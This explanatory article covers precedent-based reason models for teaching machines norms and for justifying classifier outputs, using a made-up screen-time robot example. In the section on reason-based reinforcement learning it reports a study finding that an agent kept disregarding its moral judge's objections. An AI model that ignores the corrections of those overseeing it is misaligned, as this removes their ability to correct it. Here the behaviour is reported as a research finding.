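# Precedent-Based Reason Models for Teaching Machines Norms and Explaining Their Decisions

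## Cases, factors and how a precedent constrains the next decision

Precedent-based reason models are formal accounts of how past decisions limit future ones. Philosophers and computer scientists devised them to describe the common law, in which the rulings of earlier courts bind later ones. Researchers have since applied the models to artificial intelligence in two ways. The philosophers Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty propose that a machine learn norms from individual human decisions and the reasons people give for them. Henry Prakken, who works on AI and law, and several colleagues use the models to justify the outputs of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories such as loans to grant and loans to refuse. They treat the classifier's training data as precedents and cite them to justify each output. Both approaches bear on how much of a norm a machine can learn from decided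 cases when nobody has written the norm down as a rule.

The legal practice of following earlier decisions is called *stare decisis*, Latin for "standing by things decided". Grant Lamond, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, traces it to authority. Courts must apply the law, and earlier decisions have authority over what the law is, so later courts must follow them. This explains why precedents bind, but not how. One answer is that each judgment lays down a rule, which later courts apply much as they would apply a statute. But courts also *distinguish* precedents, which means they decline to follow them because the new case has some feature that the old one lacked. If a court may rewrite the rule whenever a case is awkward, it is hard to see in what sense the rule bound it.

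Building on a proposal by Lamond, Horty first argued in 2011 that a precedent binds later courts through the earlier court's judgment about which reasons outweigh which, rather than through a rule.

### Factors, fact situations and precedents

A *factor* is a feature that a case either has or lacks and that favours one of two outcomes. The outcome it favours is its *polarity*. In a trade secrets dispute, one factor for the plaintiff is that the defendant got the secret by deceiving the plaintiff, and one factor for the defendant is that anyone could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart. These examples come from HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built in the 1980s, and its successor CATO, by Vincent Aleven. Both programs generated the arguments that good lawyers might exchange over a set of past cases, but neither determined who should win.

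A case's *fact situation* is the set of factors that describe it before a decision. A *precedent* is a decided case, consisting of a fact situation, its outcome and, in one of the two models below, the reason given for that outcome. A *case base* is a reasoner's set of precedents, and the *focus case* is the new case awaiting a decision.

This simple way of describing a dispute has limits. A factor has the same polarity whichever other factors are present. *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, by Prakken and Rosa Ratsma, points out that the models therefore cannot express that a feature favours an outcome only if another feature is also present. The field generally assumes that factors are independent in this way, which may not always be true. Somebody also has to supply the full list of factors and their polarities before the models can be used.

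### The result model

The simpler of Horty's two models uses only the facts and outcome of a precedent, not the reason the court gave. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that, under this model, a new case should be decided the same way as a precedent if it has at least all the factors that supported the precedent's outcome and no additional factors against it. Lawyers call this *a fortiori* reasoning, because the case for that outcome is at least as strong as it was in the precedent.

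To state this exactly, fix an outcome s. For any fact situation X, let pro(X) be the factors in X that favour s and con(X) the factors in X that favour the opposite outcome. The sign ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Then, in the *result model*:

> Outcome s is *forced* in a fact situation F if the case base holds a precedent with facts X and outcome s such that pro(X) ⊆ pro(F) and con(F) ⊆ con(X).

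Some features, called *dimensions*, are not simply present or absent but have many values, ordered by how strongly each favours an outcome. When cases are described by dimensions, a precedent forces its outcome in the focus case if the focus case is at least as favourable to that outcome on every dimension. Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* uses the example of a taxpayer who moves abroad for a time, where a longer stay and a larger share of income earned abroad both favour the finding that the fiscal domicile has changed. If a precedent found a change after a stay of 30 months with 60 per cent of income earned abroad, the same finding is forced at 36 months and 60 per cent, but not at 24 months and 75 per cent, because the stay is shorter.

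### The reason model

The result model leaves out the reasons judges usually give for their decisions. The *reason model* includes them by representing a precedent as ⟨X, R, s⟩, where X is the facts, R is the reason and s is the outcome. R is a set of factors drawn from pro(X), the factors that favoured the outcome, and may omit some of them. A court that cites R in effect declares that those factors alone were enough to outweigh all the factors on the other side.

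Horty turns that declaration into a *priority ordering*. Let U be any set of factors against s and V any set of factors for s. The precedent ranks U below V, written U < V, exactly when

> U ⊆ con(X) and R ⊆ V.

The first condition limits the ranking to opposing factors that were present in the precedent, since the court weighed only those. Under the second, if R was enough, then R with further support is also enough. The ordering of a whole case base is the collection of all the rankings its precedents yield.

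The rest of the model follows from the requirement that the ordering not contradict itself. A case base is *consistent* if there are no sets U and V for which it yields both U < V and V < U. A new decision, with its outcome and reason, is permissible if adding it to a consistent case base leaves the case base consistent. An outcome is forced if no permissible decision reaches the opposite outcome.

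Applying the last definition directly would mean trying every possible reason for the opposite outcome. Prakken proves that a much quicker test gives the same answer for consistent case bases. Outcome s is forced in F exactly when some precedent ⟨X, R, s⟩ satisfies R ⊆ pro(F) and con(F) ⊆ con(X). This means that the focus case contains the precedent's reason and has no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. The definition of the result model differs only in using pro(X) instead of R, so the result model is the special case of the reason model in which every court cites every factor that favours its decision.

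### An invented example: screen time

Suppose that a home robot has to decide whether a child may have screen time. The example is made up, and so are its factors. Three of them favour allowing it:

- a1: the child has finished the homework
- a2: the child has done the chores
- a3: it is the weekend

Three favour refusing:

- b1: it is close to bedtime
- b2: the child has already had two hours of screen time that day
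- b3: a younger sibling is asleep in the room

The case base holds one precedent, a decision by a parent. The homework was finished (a1), the chores were done (a2), and it was close to bedtime (b1). The parent allowed screen time and gave the finished homework, {a1}, as the reason. The precedent thus ranks {b1} below {a1} and below every larger set of favourable factors that includes a1.

On the next evening the homework is finished and it is close to bedtime, but the child has not done the chores, so the facts are {a1, b1}. Under the result model the precedent does not settle the matter, because a2 supported the earlier outcome and is now missing. Under the reason model the precedent forces "allow". The parent did not rely on the chores, so the precedent ranks {b1} below {a1}. The only ground for refusing would be b1, and refusing on that ground would reverse this ranking.

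A day later the facts are {a1, b1, b2}: homework is finished, bedtime is close, and two hours of screen time are already used up. The robot may now refuse screen time by citing b2, which puts {a1} below {b2}. Nothing in the case base contradicts this ranking, because b2 was not present when the parent decided. The robot may not cite b1 alone, because that would again put {a1} below {b1} and contradict the precedent. It may also allow screen time on the ground a1. The table adds a few more situations, all judged against the same precedent.

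| Fact situation | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| {a1, a2, a3, b1} | "allow" forced | "allow" forced |
| {a1, a3, b1} | open | "allow" forced |
| {a1, b1} | open | "allow" forced |
| {a2, b1} | open | open |
| {a1, b1, b2} | open | open, but a refusal must cite b2 |

Six factors make 64 possible fact situations. This precedent forces an outcome in four of them under the result model, including its own, and in eight under the reason model.

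*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) shows where the two models differ by translating each precedent into a constraint on a classifier. The result model requires the classifier to give the precedent's outcome to the precedent's own fact situation, while the reason model requires it to give that outcome to a smaller situation containing only the cited reason and the opposing factors. In the reason model, the parent's decision on {a1, a2, b1} therefore constrains later decisions exactly as a decision to allow screen time in {a1, b1} would. Liu and colleagues prove that a case base is consistent if and only if some classifier can meet all these constraints while never switching away from an outcome because a case gained support for it or lost opposition to it. The classifier may return "undecided" where the precedents leave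 both outcomes open. This result formally connects the two uses of precedent in AI, since it lets one treat a body of rulings and a set of labelled training examples as the same kind of object.

The result model and the reason model differ in that only the reason model needs precedents to come with reasons. Training examples have outcomes but no reasons, so researchers who use precedents to justify a classifier's outputs have worked mostly with the result model. Canavotto and Horty need the reason model because they want a machine to learn from people who explain their decisions.

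### Distinguishing a precedent

When the robot refuses screen time on the ground b2, it distinguishes the precedent as a court would. It relies on a consideration that the parent never had to weigh, without denying that the parent's reason, a1, also applies to the new case or claiming that the parent was wrong.

Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, gives a legal version. A court once held that an airline did not discriminate when it kept a passenger's crocodile off a flight. The animal was on a leash or in a cage, which favoured the passenger, but the court ruled for the airline because the animal posed a risk to safety or hygiene. Now a passenger with a dog sues. The dog is also leashed and poses some risk, but it is the passenger's assistance animal. The new court may not cite the leash as its reason for finding for the passenger, since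 the earlier court ranked that consideration below the risk, but it may cite the dog's status as an assistance animal. In general, a court must follow an applicable precedent unless it can cite at least one opposing factor that was absent from the precedent's facts.

What *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* calls the strict model allows less freedom, because a precedent binds whenever its reason applies to the new case. A robot built on that model would have to allow screen time in {a1, b1, b2}, and in any other situation where the homework was finished, regardless of other factors.

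Legal theorists had described the same practice in terms of rules well before the reason model existed. Joseph Raz, drawing on A. W. B. Simpson, held that a later court may modify an earlier rule only by narrowing it, and only if the narrowed rule still gives the original outcome in the case that introduced it and in any later case that relied on it. Take the parent's decision as the rule "allow screen time if the homework is finished". The robot may narrow this to "allow it if the homework is finished, unless the child has already had two hours", because the narrowed rule still gives "allow" on the parent's facts. It may not add "unless it is close to bedtime", because it was close to bedtime when the parent said yes. The priority ordering gave the same verdicts for b2 and b1, and Horty has proved that the two accounts always permit the same decisions. His account also explains why Raz's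 two conditions, which can look arbitrary, are the right ones, since a court must meet them to respect the weighing that earlier courts have already done.

### What each decision adds

Before the robot ruled on {a1, b1, b2}, the case base contained no comparison between finished homework and a used-up allowance of screen time, so the robot could have decided either way. Canavotto's *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases* shows that this is one of only three possibilities: in any situation the reasoner must decide one way, must decide the other way, or may do either. Precedent determines the decision in the first two, but in the third the reasoner must choose for itself, and its choice becomes a new precedent.

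So the refusal on the ground b2 creates a household norm as well as applying existing ones. The enlarged case base ranks {a1} below {b2}. After that, a child who has finished the homework and had two hours of screen time will get a refusal even if bedtime is far off, unless someone can cite a further factor in the child's favour. The two precedents together now force an outcome in 16 of the 64 possible situations, eight each way.

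The decider also controls how far the new norm reaches by choosing which reason to cite. If the robot had cited both the late hour and the used-up allowance, {b1, b2}, its refusal would have been just as permissible but would have constrained later decisions less. It could then still say yes to a child who had finished their homework and had two hours of screen time, but asked in the early afternoon. Fewer later cases contain every factor in a larger set, so a decider who is unsure how much weight a consideration deserves can limit the commitment by citing more factors.

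The order of decisions therefore matters. Suppose {a1, b1, b2} had come up on an evening before the robot had to decide, and a second parent had allowed screen time because the homework was finished. That decision would have ranked {b1, b2} below {a1}, and the robot's refusal on exactly the same facts would have been impermissible. Two households that start from the same precedent can thus end up with opposite norms without either contradicting its own earlier decisions. Courts are familiar with this effect. When a machine learns norms this way, early decisions, including hasty ones, have an unusual influence on later ones.

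### Precedents that already conflict

The definitions above assume a consistent case base, which Canavotto calls unrealistic. Real precedents conflict, and researchers have measured how often they do so in actual data. Under the original definition, taken literally, a decision is permissible only if the case base is consistent after the decision is added, so no decision is permissible once the case base is inconsistent.

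Canavotto works out a repair that Horty had suggested, which requires that a new decision introduce no *new* inconsistencies. Suppose that alongside the first parent's decision the case base holds a refusal in {a1, b1, b2} on the ground b1, which the first decision had ruled out. The case base now ranks {b1} below {a1} and {a1} below {b1}. Next the robot faces {a1, a2, b1, b2}. A refusal on the ground b1 would rank {a1, a2} below {b1}. This is impermissible because it creates a new conflict with the first parent's decision, which put {b1} below {a1} and so below {a1, a2} as well. A refusal on the combined ground {b1, b2} creates no conflict, so it is permissible. By the same reasoning, the robot may allow screen time on the ground {a1, a2}, but not on the ground a1 alone. The bad precedent has damaged the guidance on weighing homework against bedtime, but the rest of the ordering is still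 usable.

Canavotto proves that under this rule a permissible decision always exists, however inconsistent the case base, so a reasoner never faces two contradictory obligations. Checking whether a case base is consistent is also feasible, because it only requires comparing the reasons cited in precedents with opposite outcomes. With p decisions one way and q the other, this takes p × q comparisons, whereas comparing all possible pairs of opposing reasons would take a number of steps that doubles with every added factor. Two precedents with opposite outcomes conflict exactly when each one's reason was present in the other's facts.

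Whether a case base counts as consistent depends on the model. If a case base contains the first parent's decision and a refusal in {a1, b1} on the ground b1, the two decisions contradict each other in the reason model but not in the result model, because the second child had not done the chores and so had a weaker case. Recorded reasons make precedents more informative and also reveal conflicts that outcomes alone would hide.

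### How much the stated reason can carry

The extra force of the reason model comes entirely from the factors that a decider leaves out of the reason. In the example, the parent leaves out the chores. There are two ways to challenge this reliance on omitted factors.

One is to ask whether a missing factor is itself a consideration. If "chores not done" counts as a factor against screen time, then the situation written above as {a1, b1} contains a third factor that the precedent lacked. The robot may cite that factor and refuse, so "allow" is no longer forced. Prakken shows that such additions never change what the result model forces, but that they can remove constraints from the reason model, as here. There seems to be no general rule for when to make them. Mullins notes that bribing the plaintiff's employee counts against a defendant in a trade-secrets case, while the absence of bribery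 does not count in the defendant's favour. A factor may also be absent only because nobody knows whether it applies. Horty suggests deciding factor by factor, which is sensible, but it lets whoever draws up the list decide part of what the precedent means.

The other is to reinterpret the precedent. Courts sometimes avoid an earlier decision by treating a fact that the earlier court did not rely on as having been necessary all along. Mullins's example is the English doctrine of common employment, which made employees instead of employers liable for injuries to fellow workers. Before the doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided it by reading the old cases as applying only to workers engaged in the same activity. In the household, a second parent might insist that the first decision rested on homework *and* chores. The reason becomes {a1, a2}, and the precedent no longer settles {a1,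 b1}. Mullins proves that if deciders may do this without limit, the reason model collapses into the result model, because they can always enlarge a reason until it includes every factor that favoured the outcome, and the reason originally stated no longer constrains them.

He argues that reinterpretation of this kind is a restricted form of overruling, which needs its own justification, and that plausible limits on it keep the two models distinct in practice. He therefore does not conclude that the reason model fails. Horty also regards such reinterpretation as disguised overruling. The proof does show that the reason model describes a community whose members take one another's stated reasons seriously, and the model is of little use where they do not.

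A last limitation is that the standard model is flat, with factors bearing directly on the outcome, whereas people tend to reason in steps. Canavotto and Horty's *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* describes two parents, Jo and Jack, who respect each other's rulings on ice cream. Emma folded her clothes, so she tidied her room, so she behaved at home. She was also inattentive at school, so she misbehaved there. Jo decides that behaving at home outweighs misbehaving at school and lets Emma have ice cream. Max, who made his bed but interrupted his teacher, then asks Jack. In a flat model, the two cases have no factor in common, so Jack is free to refuse. In a model that keeps the intermediate steps, both children behaved at home and misbehaved at school, and Jo has already ranked those two considerations, so Jack has to say yes. Flattening a set of decisions can also add constraints that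 were not there when the steps were in place.

Canavotto and Horty use the ice cream example because they study legal precedent to understand normative reasoning more generally. They write that they expect its formal tools to be useful in ethics and AI.

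## Teaching a machine norms one decision at a time

Researchers in machine ethics try to design artificial agents that act in ethically acceptable ways. They have usually given machines norms either by writing the norms in a formal language or by training a model on examples. In *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022), Canavotto and Horty propose an alternative, based on the common law, in which a machine acquires norms from individual decisions.

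Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, describe the drawbacks of the two usual methods. Hand-written norms have a clear meaning, and people can follow how a system applies them, but the designers must foresee every circumstance that might matter. Training avoids that work, and Delphi, a neural network trained on moral judgements in ordinary language, handles new situations well. But it is unclear which norms such a network has learned or how to make its decisions intelligible, as Alcaraz and colleagues note, citing Canavotto and Horty. The designers of a screen-time robot would have to choose between trying to list every combination of homework, chores and bedtimes in advance and training a network without knowing whether it was responding to the homework or to the time of day.

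Several systems combine the two methods. In GenEth, by Michael and Susan Anderson, experts name the ethically relevant features of a domain and say which action is right in a set of dilemmas. A program then derives general principles from their answers. Alcaraz and colleagues use decided cases to estimate a numerical weight for each reason. A machine built on the reason model keeps the decisions themselves, with their reasons, and works out from them what it must do, without deriving principles or weights.

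Canavotto summarised the proposal in an abstract for a 2023 seminar, published in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues). She describes joint work with Horty and Eric Pacuit on a hybrid approach whose norms accumulate in a way that is "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". The norms grow one case at a time, many people can contribute, and each contribution answers a situation somebody faced. She names a robot childminder as a possible application. The invented household with the screen-time robot is a small version of this, and it is enough to show what the approach requires of people.

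### Asking and storing

A robot could use the reason model to learn in five steps:

1. Describe the situation by its factors.
2. Look for a precedent whose reason is present in the situation and whose facts already included every opposing factor now present. If there is one, it forces its outcome, so act on it.
3. If there is none, ask a person for a decision and a reason.
4. Compare the answer with the precedents that have the opposite outcome. It conflicts with one of them exactly when each decision's reason was present in the other's facts. If there is a conflict, show the person that precedent and ask again.
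5. Store the facts, the outcome and the reason as a new precedent.

On Monday the robot's case base is empty. The child has finished the homework (a1) and done the chores (a2), and it is close to bedtime (b1). The robot asks a parent, who allows screen time because the homework is finished. On Tuesday the facts are the same except that the chores are not done. Monday's precedent forces "allow", so the robot does not ask.

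On Wednesday the homework is finished (a1), bedtime is close (b1), and the child has already had two hours of screen time (b2). No precedent covers b2, so the robot asks again. Suppose the parent refuses because bedtime is close. This conflicts with Monday's decision, when the parent said yes because of a1 even though b1 was also present. The robot reminds the parent that bedtime was just as close on Monday. The parent then says that the real problem is the two hours, and the robot stores a refusal based on b2. On Thursday the homework is finished and the child has again had two hours of screen time, so the robot refuses without asking, even though it is only mid-afternoon.

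The consistency check can reject a parent's reason, but it never rejects the decision as long as some listed factor supports it. Suppose the parent cites every factor that supports the decision. That reason could conflict only with a precedent for the opposite outcome whose own reason is present now and whose facts included all the factors the parent cited. But such a precedent would have forced the opposite outcome at step 2, and the robot would not have asked. A parent whose reason is rejected can therefore always get the same decision accepted by citing more factors.

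The same fact lets the robot handle a parent who says only yes or no, by recording the answer as if the parent had cited every factor in its favour. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes precedents of this kind as ones in which all those factors count as equally decisive. One case base can therefore hold both explained and unexplained decisions.

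Occasionally an answer reveals a gap in the robot's list of factors. Suppose that on Saturday the only listed factor that applies is the weekend (a3), which favours screen time, and the parent refuses anyway. No listed factor supports the refusal, so the parent must have another reason, perhaps that the child is ill. The robot cannot store the decision until somebody adds that factor to the list.

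### How much one decision settles

The number of situations that a precedent settles follows from the test in step 2. Every such situation must contain the precedent's reason and must lack the opposing factors that the precedent lacked. The remaining factors may be present or absent. These are the favourable factors outside the reason and the opposing factors that were present in the precedent. Each of them doubles the count, so

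> situations settled = 2^(favouring factors outside the reason + opposing factors present).

On Monday, the favourable factors a2 and a3 were outside the reason, and b1 was the only opposing factor present. The decision therefore settles 2³ = 8 of the 64 possible situations. Had the parent given no reason, a2 would have counted as part of the reason, and the decision would have settled 2² = 4. Wednesday's refusal on the ground b2 leaves b1 and b3 (a younger sibling is asleep) outside the reason, and a1 is the only factor present on the other side. The refusal settles another 8 situations, which don't overlap with Monday's because they all contain b2 and none of Monday's do. The table counts each decision separately.

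| Decision | Reason given | Situations settled, of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| allow in {a1, a2, b1} | none | 4 |
| allow in {a1, a2, b1} | {a1} | 8 |
| refuse in {a1, b1, b2} | none | 4 |
| refuse in {a1, b1, b2} | {b2} | 8 |
| allow in {a1, a2, a3, b1, b2, b3} | none | 8 |
| allow in {a1, a2, a3, b1, b2, b3} | {a1} | 32 |

The machine learns the most from hard cases, as the last row shows. If a parent allows screen time because the homework is finished, despite all three opposing factors, that decision settles every situation in which the homework is finished, whereas allowing it when nothing counts against it settles at most four situations.

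A stated reason doubles the number of situations a case settles, relative to a bare label, for each favourable factor that was present but not cited. If only one factor supported the decision, the reason adds nothing, because the label already shows what the decision rested on. Labels alone can therefore be very informative if the cases are well chosen. Suppose a parent ranks the factors strictly, with homework first, then bedtime, chores, the two hours, the weekend and the sleeping sibling. Take one case for each factor, in which that factor is the only one supporting its side and all the lower-ranked factors on the other side are present. Six yes-or-no answers then settle 63 of the 64 situations, all except the one with no factors.

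A family's evenings are not so conveniently arranged, and many parents' priorities are not so strict. On an ordinary evening, several reasons support the decision at once, and a label does not show which of them mattered. By naming the homework as the reason on Monday, the parent also decided in advance the simpler case that came up on Tuesday, when the chores were not done.

The share of situations that one decision settles shrinks quickly as the list of factors grows. With ten factors on each side, there are 1,048,576 possible situations. A decision with five factors for it and three against settles 2,048 of them if the decider cites two factors, and 256 if the decider gives no reason. Even the larger number is only one situation in 512. A robot with a long list of factors would depend on the same few situations recurring, as they may well do in a household with regular habits.

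### Whether people can name their reasons

The extra reach is useful only if people state reasons they will stand by. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose an artificial agent that learns from moral criticism. They claim, but do not test, that telling someone what they did wrong and why comes naturally to humans. It is plausible that people readily offer reasons, but the reason model needs a list of factors that is enough by itself to outweigh everything on the other side. A parent who says "yes, you've finished your homework" may only be mentioning the first thing that came to mind, and may have cared just as much about the chores. The robot will still treat the remark as a ruling that finished homework outweighs a late hour, whether or not the chores are done.

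Citing too many factors is fairly harmless, because the robot then asks about evenings it could have handled alone. Citing too few is worse, because the robot then acts without asking on evenings when the parent would have said no, and the mistake may go unnoticed.

One reply to the worry about introspection is that the model does not need an accurate account of what moved the parent. Citing a reason commits a person to treating it as sufficient in later cases, which they can do without knowing exactly what moved them. Later courts likewise rely on the grounds a judge gives, whatever actually swayed the judge. The robot can also check the commitment before storing it. On Monday it could ask whether the answer would be the same if the homework were the only thing in the child's favour. If the parent says no, the robot adds the chores to the reason. One such question is enough to confirm any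 reason, although finding out what to add may take more. This reply seems good, but it assumes that people can judge a hypothetical evening as reliably as a real one.

People also give reasons in terms that are not on the list. A parent is more likely to say that the child "has been good today" than to cite a1. Canavotto and Horty handle such reasons by letting precedents settle intermediate questions as well as final outcomes, an idea they trace to Karl Branting and to Prakken and Giovanni Sartor. A robot could then learn what counts as being good from one set of decisions and what being good outweighs from another.

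### Whether several people can share a case base

In law, judges share the priority ordering. Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* describes courts as generating "a social priority ordering on reasons", and says the point of the practice is social coordination. Coordination is useful in a household too. If both parents teach the robot and it follows a single case base, the child gets the same answer whichever parent is at home.

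The parents may weigh things differently, and the shared ordering may suit neither of them. The mathematics limits this risk because a single precedent is enough to force an outcome. Every answer the robot gives without asking therefore rests on a ruling that one identifiable person made for a stated reason, so pooling the decisions cannot produce an answer that no decider is committed to. The robot can also say whose ruling it is following, which makes disagreements easier to find.

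One parent's ruling still binds the other, but the comparison with courts is weaker here. Judges follow colleagues they disagree with because their office requires it, and a higher court can settle the dispute. Parents hold no such office, so the shared case base works only if they have agreed to respect each other's decisions. Even then they may contradict each other, although Canavotto's rule against adding new inconsistencies keeps the rest of the case base usable.

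The problem is greater for a manufacturer that sells the robot to thousands of families. Pooling their decisions would fill the case base quickly, but it would impose one family's views about bedtime on another that never accepted them. It seems better to keep a separate case base for each group of people who accept one another's rulings, even though every new household then starts with an empty one.

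### Whether early decisions deserve to bind later ones

The reason model describes how precedents bind and assumes that they should. Legal theorists have not agreed on one justification for following precedent, even for courts. Duxbury (2008), in *The nature and authority of precedent*, finds no single principle behind its authority, only several arguments that create a presumption in favour of following it, which other considerations can rebut.

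Some of these arguments also apply to a household. A child who hurried through homework because of Monday's ruling can fairly complain if the same facts lead to a refusal on Tuesday. Two siblings in the same position can expect the same treatment. The argument from coordination applies wherever several people have to live with the robot's decisions. The argument from legal authority is harder to apply, since one parent's decision is not a source of law for the other. When one person is teaching a private assistant that affects nobody else, there is little reason for that person's earlier decisions to limit later ones.

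Even if these arguments hold, the first decision may have been a bad one, and a careless answer on the first evening can shape the household's norms for months. The natural remedy is to let people overrule precedents, which is easy with a case base. If the parent withdraws Monday's decision, the eight situations it settled become open again at once, and the eight settled by Wednesday's decision do not change. A trained network has no single stored item that its owner could delete to get the same effect.

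Overruling needs limits, though. If either parent can delete any precedent whenever it is inconvenient, the precedents no longer constrain anybody. A reasonable compromise would be to make the robot show the old decision and its reason, and to require the parent to say that the decision was wrong before overruling it. This keeps the presumption in favour of precedent without making it absolute. The model does not specify who may overrule whom, so somebody still has to decide that.

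### Agents that learn reasons from a moral judge

Baum and colleagues have applied a related idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. They give the agent a *reason theory*, a set of rules linking morally relevant facts to obligations, together with a ranking of the rules. This theory follows Horty's earlier formal account of reasons. The agent revises it when a *moral judge*, which may be a person or a program, criticises what the agent has done. Canavotto and Horty's 2022 paper inspired this revision step.

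The example is a grid world in which the agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People walk about, and some fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. The agent can also push someone in by stepping onto the bridge square where that person is standing. An ideal reason theory for this world contains two rules, which require the agent to wait if somebody is on the bridge and to rescue anybody who is drowning.

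At each step the agent identifies the morally relevant facts and finds the rules that apply. If no single action satisfies all of them, it follows the higher-ranked rule, or chooses at random if it has no ranking. It then excludes every action that would violate the obligations it has adopted. If the judge objects to what the agent does, it gives the obligation the agent should have met and the fact that grounded it. The agent adds the corresponding rule if it is new, and ranks it above all the rules it had just followed. Suppose one person is drowning while another blocks the bridge, and the agent happens to choose to wait. The judge replies that it should have attempted the rescue because someone was drowning. From then on the agent ranks rescuing above waiting.

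The household robot asks people before it acts, whereas Baum and colleagues' agent acts first and learns from their criticism. The agent starts with no rules, so it ignores a drowning person until the judge objects. However, it can learn that a fact is a reason, while the screen-time robot needs the polarity of every factor from the start. Learning from failures is acceptable in a simulation, but in the real world a person could drown before the agent learned to help.

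The agent's theory is also less expressive than the reason model, because each reason is a single fact and the ranking compares rules only in pairs. A parent might allow screen time after homework when it is close to bedtime, and also when the two hours are used up, but refuse when both are true. The reason model treats this as consistent, since {b1, b2} can outweigh {a1} even though neither factor does so alone. In the agent's theory, the homework rule would have to rank above both the bedtime rule and the two-hours rule individually but below them together, which the ranking cannot express. To object to the third decision, the judge would have to name one of the two facts, which would contradict an earlier ranking. Baum and colleagues recognise that human feedback may be inconsistent, but leave the problem to later work. Their published algorithm has no counterpart to the check in step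 4.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a version of this agent and ran the first tests. The judge was a program with a fixed theory, not a person. It taught the agent the two duties and ranked rescuing above not pushing people off the bridge. The agent first trained separately to deliver packages, rescue people and predict collisions. After it then received the judge's feedback for 100 episodes, its reason theory matched the judge's.

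Dargasz then tested the agent in 1,000 episodes. It delivered the package every time and carried out the rescue in all 631 episodes in which somebody fell into the water. It pushed people off the bridge 44 times, matching the number of episodes in which its two duties conflicted. The agent was therefore following the judge's ranking, which allows it to push one person into the water on the way to saving another. Dargasz argues that this ranking is defensible if the judge cannot estimate how long the drowning person will last or how likely a collision is to push the other person in. The experiment shows that the method can recover two rules and one ranking from a judge that never contradicts itself. It does not test whether people could teach the agent, and the simulation supplied the morally relevant facts ready-made.

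Even after the agent had learned the right reasons, it and the judge sometimes disagreed about how to fulfil its duties. The judge expected the agent to stay off an occupied bridge, but the agent had learned only to avoid pushing anyone and would still step onto it. The judge also wanted it to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but it went to the nearest person. The judge kept objecting, and the agent disregarded the objections because its reasoning was already correct. The judge's feedback consists only of an obligation and a reason, so the judge has no way to say that the agent had the right reason but acted on it badly. The household robot largely avoids this difficulty, since allowing or refusing screen time is a simple act.

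The other finding is that a norm introduced late can make a machine's existing habits useless. Dargasz set up a world with two bridges, where a motionless person permanently blocked the shorter one. An agent trained without the restriction on pushing chose the blocked bridge for its deliveries because it was shorter. When Dargasz then switched the restriction on, the agent kept trying to enter that bridge and delivered nothing in 1,000 episodes. A second agent, trained with the restriction in force, used the other bridge and delivered the package every time without pushing anybody. A machine that receives its norms one at a time may therefore have to relearn parts of its behaviour after each one.

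### Combining decisions with written norms

Horty is also working on norms for machines with Agata Ciabattoni, a logician at TU Wien, and Cristinel Mateis of the Austrian Institute of Technology. Ciabattoni leads their project, AXAIS, which the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF) is funding from December 2024 to November 2028. According to WWTF's *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems*, the team wants to automatically translate large collections of written norms, such as road traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can apply and explain. It plans to combine language processing with logic and legal reasoning, and lists large language models among its topics.

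The project also aims to derive complex normative information from simple decisions, as lawyers do when they argue from cases. Written norms could complement these decisions well. A traffic code already covers thousands of situations that a machine with an empty case base would otherwise have to ask about, so starting with the code would ease the slow start. Decisions would be most useful where the code has no rule or relies on judgement. In Ciabattoni and colleagues' seminar report, Louise Dennis, who has worked on formalising the UK Highway Code, gives its instruction to be considerate to other road users as an example of a rule that relies on judgement.

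## Justifying a classifier's output by citing precedents

Unlike the screen-time robot, which learns from decisions that come with reasons, most classifiers learn from decisions that come only with a label. A bank might train one on old loan applications marked "granted" or "refused", then use it to sort new ones. When the classifier refuses an applicant, the bank may be unable to say why, because the supplier keeps the model secret or the model is too complicated for anyone to understand.

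In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma treat such a refusal like a ruling that a lawyer has to defend by citing precedents. The old applications are the precedents, the new application is the focus case, and the classifier's output is the outcome to defend. Their method finds and cites an old application with the same outcome, then answers the objections an opponent could raise. The method is now called *a fortiori case-based argumentation*, or AF-CBA.

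### Training examples as precedents

*Justification in Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2022) compares a machine-learning system that uses its training data to label a new input with a court that uses decided cases to rule on new facts. In both settings, the new decision should stay as close as possible to the earlier ones. The analogy fits best where the labels record human decisions, as with loans or hiring. It fits less well where they record events or facts, such as whether a customer left a phone company or whether a mushroom was poisonous, because these are evidence about new cases but do not bind them.

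AF-CBA needs three things:

- labelled examples with two possible outcomes, usually the classifier's own training data, although Peters, Bex and Prakken (2026), in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*, note that an archive of earlier classifications would also do
- the polarity of every factor or, for a dimension, the order in which its values favour an outcome
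- the classifier's output for the input in question

Citing precedents to justify an output does not require looking inside the classifier, so it works with any classifier. For the same reason, it provides only a post-hoc justification, an argument that the output is acceptable rather than an explanation of how the classifier reached it.

Experts can supply the polarities, or a program can estimate them from the data. Prakken and Ratsma estimated them from correlations. If higher values of a feature tend to accompany an outcome, higher values count in favour of that outcome. For a feature such as colour, they ranked the colours by how strongly each correlates with the outcome. This method can assign the wrong polarity when features interact. For example, purple might make a mushroom more likely to be edible only if the mushroom is large, but a correlation would give purple the same polarity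 in small mushrooms.

Because labels come without reasons, AF-CBA builds on the result model rather than the full reason model. It also reverses the usual order of legal argument by starting from an outcome the classifier has already predicted, whereas HYPO and its successors start from undecided facts and produce arguments for each side.

### Relevant differences and the best precedent

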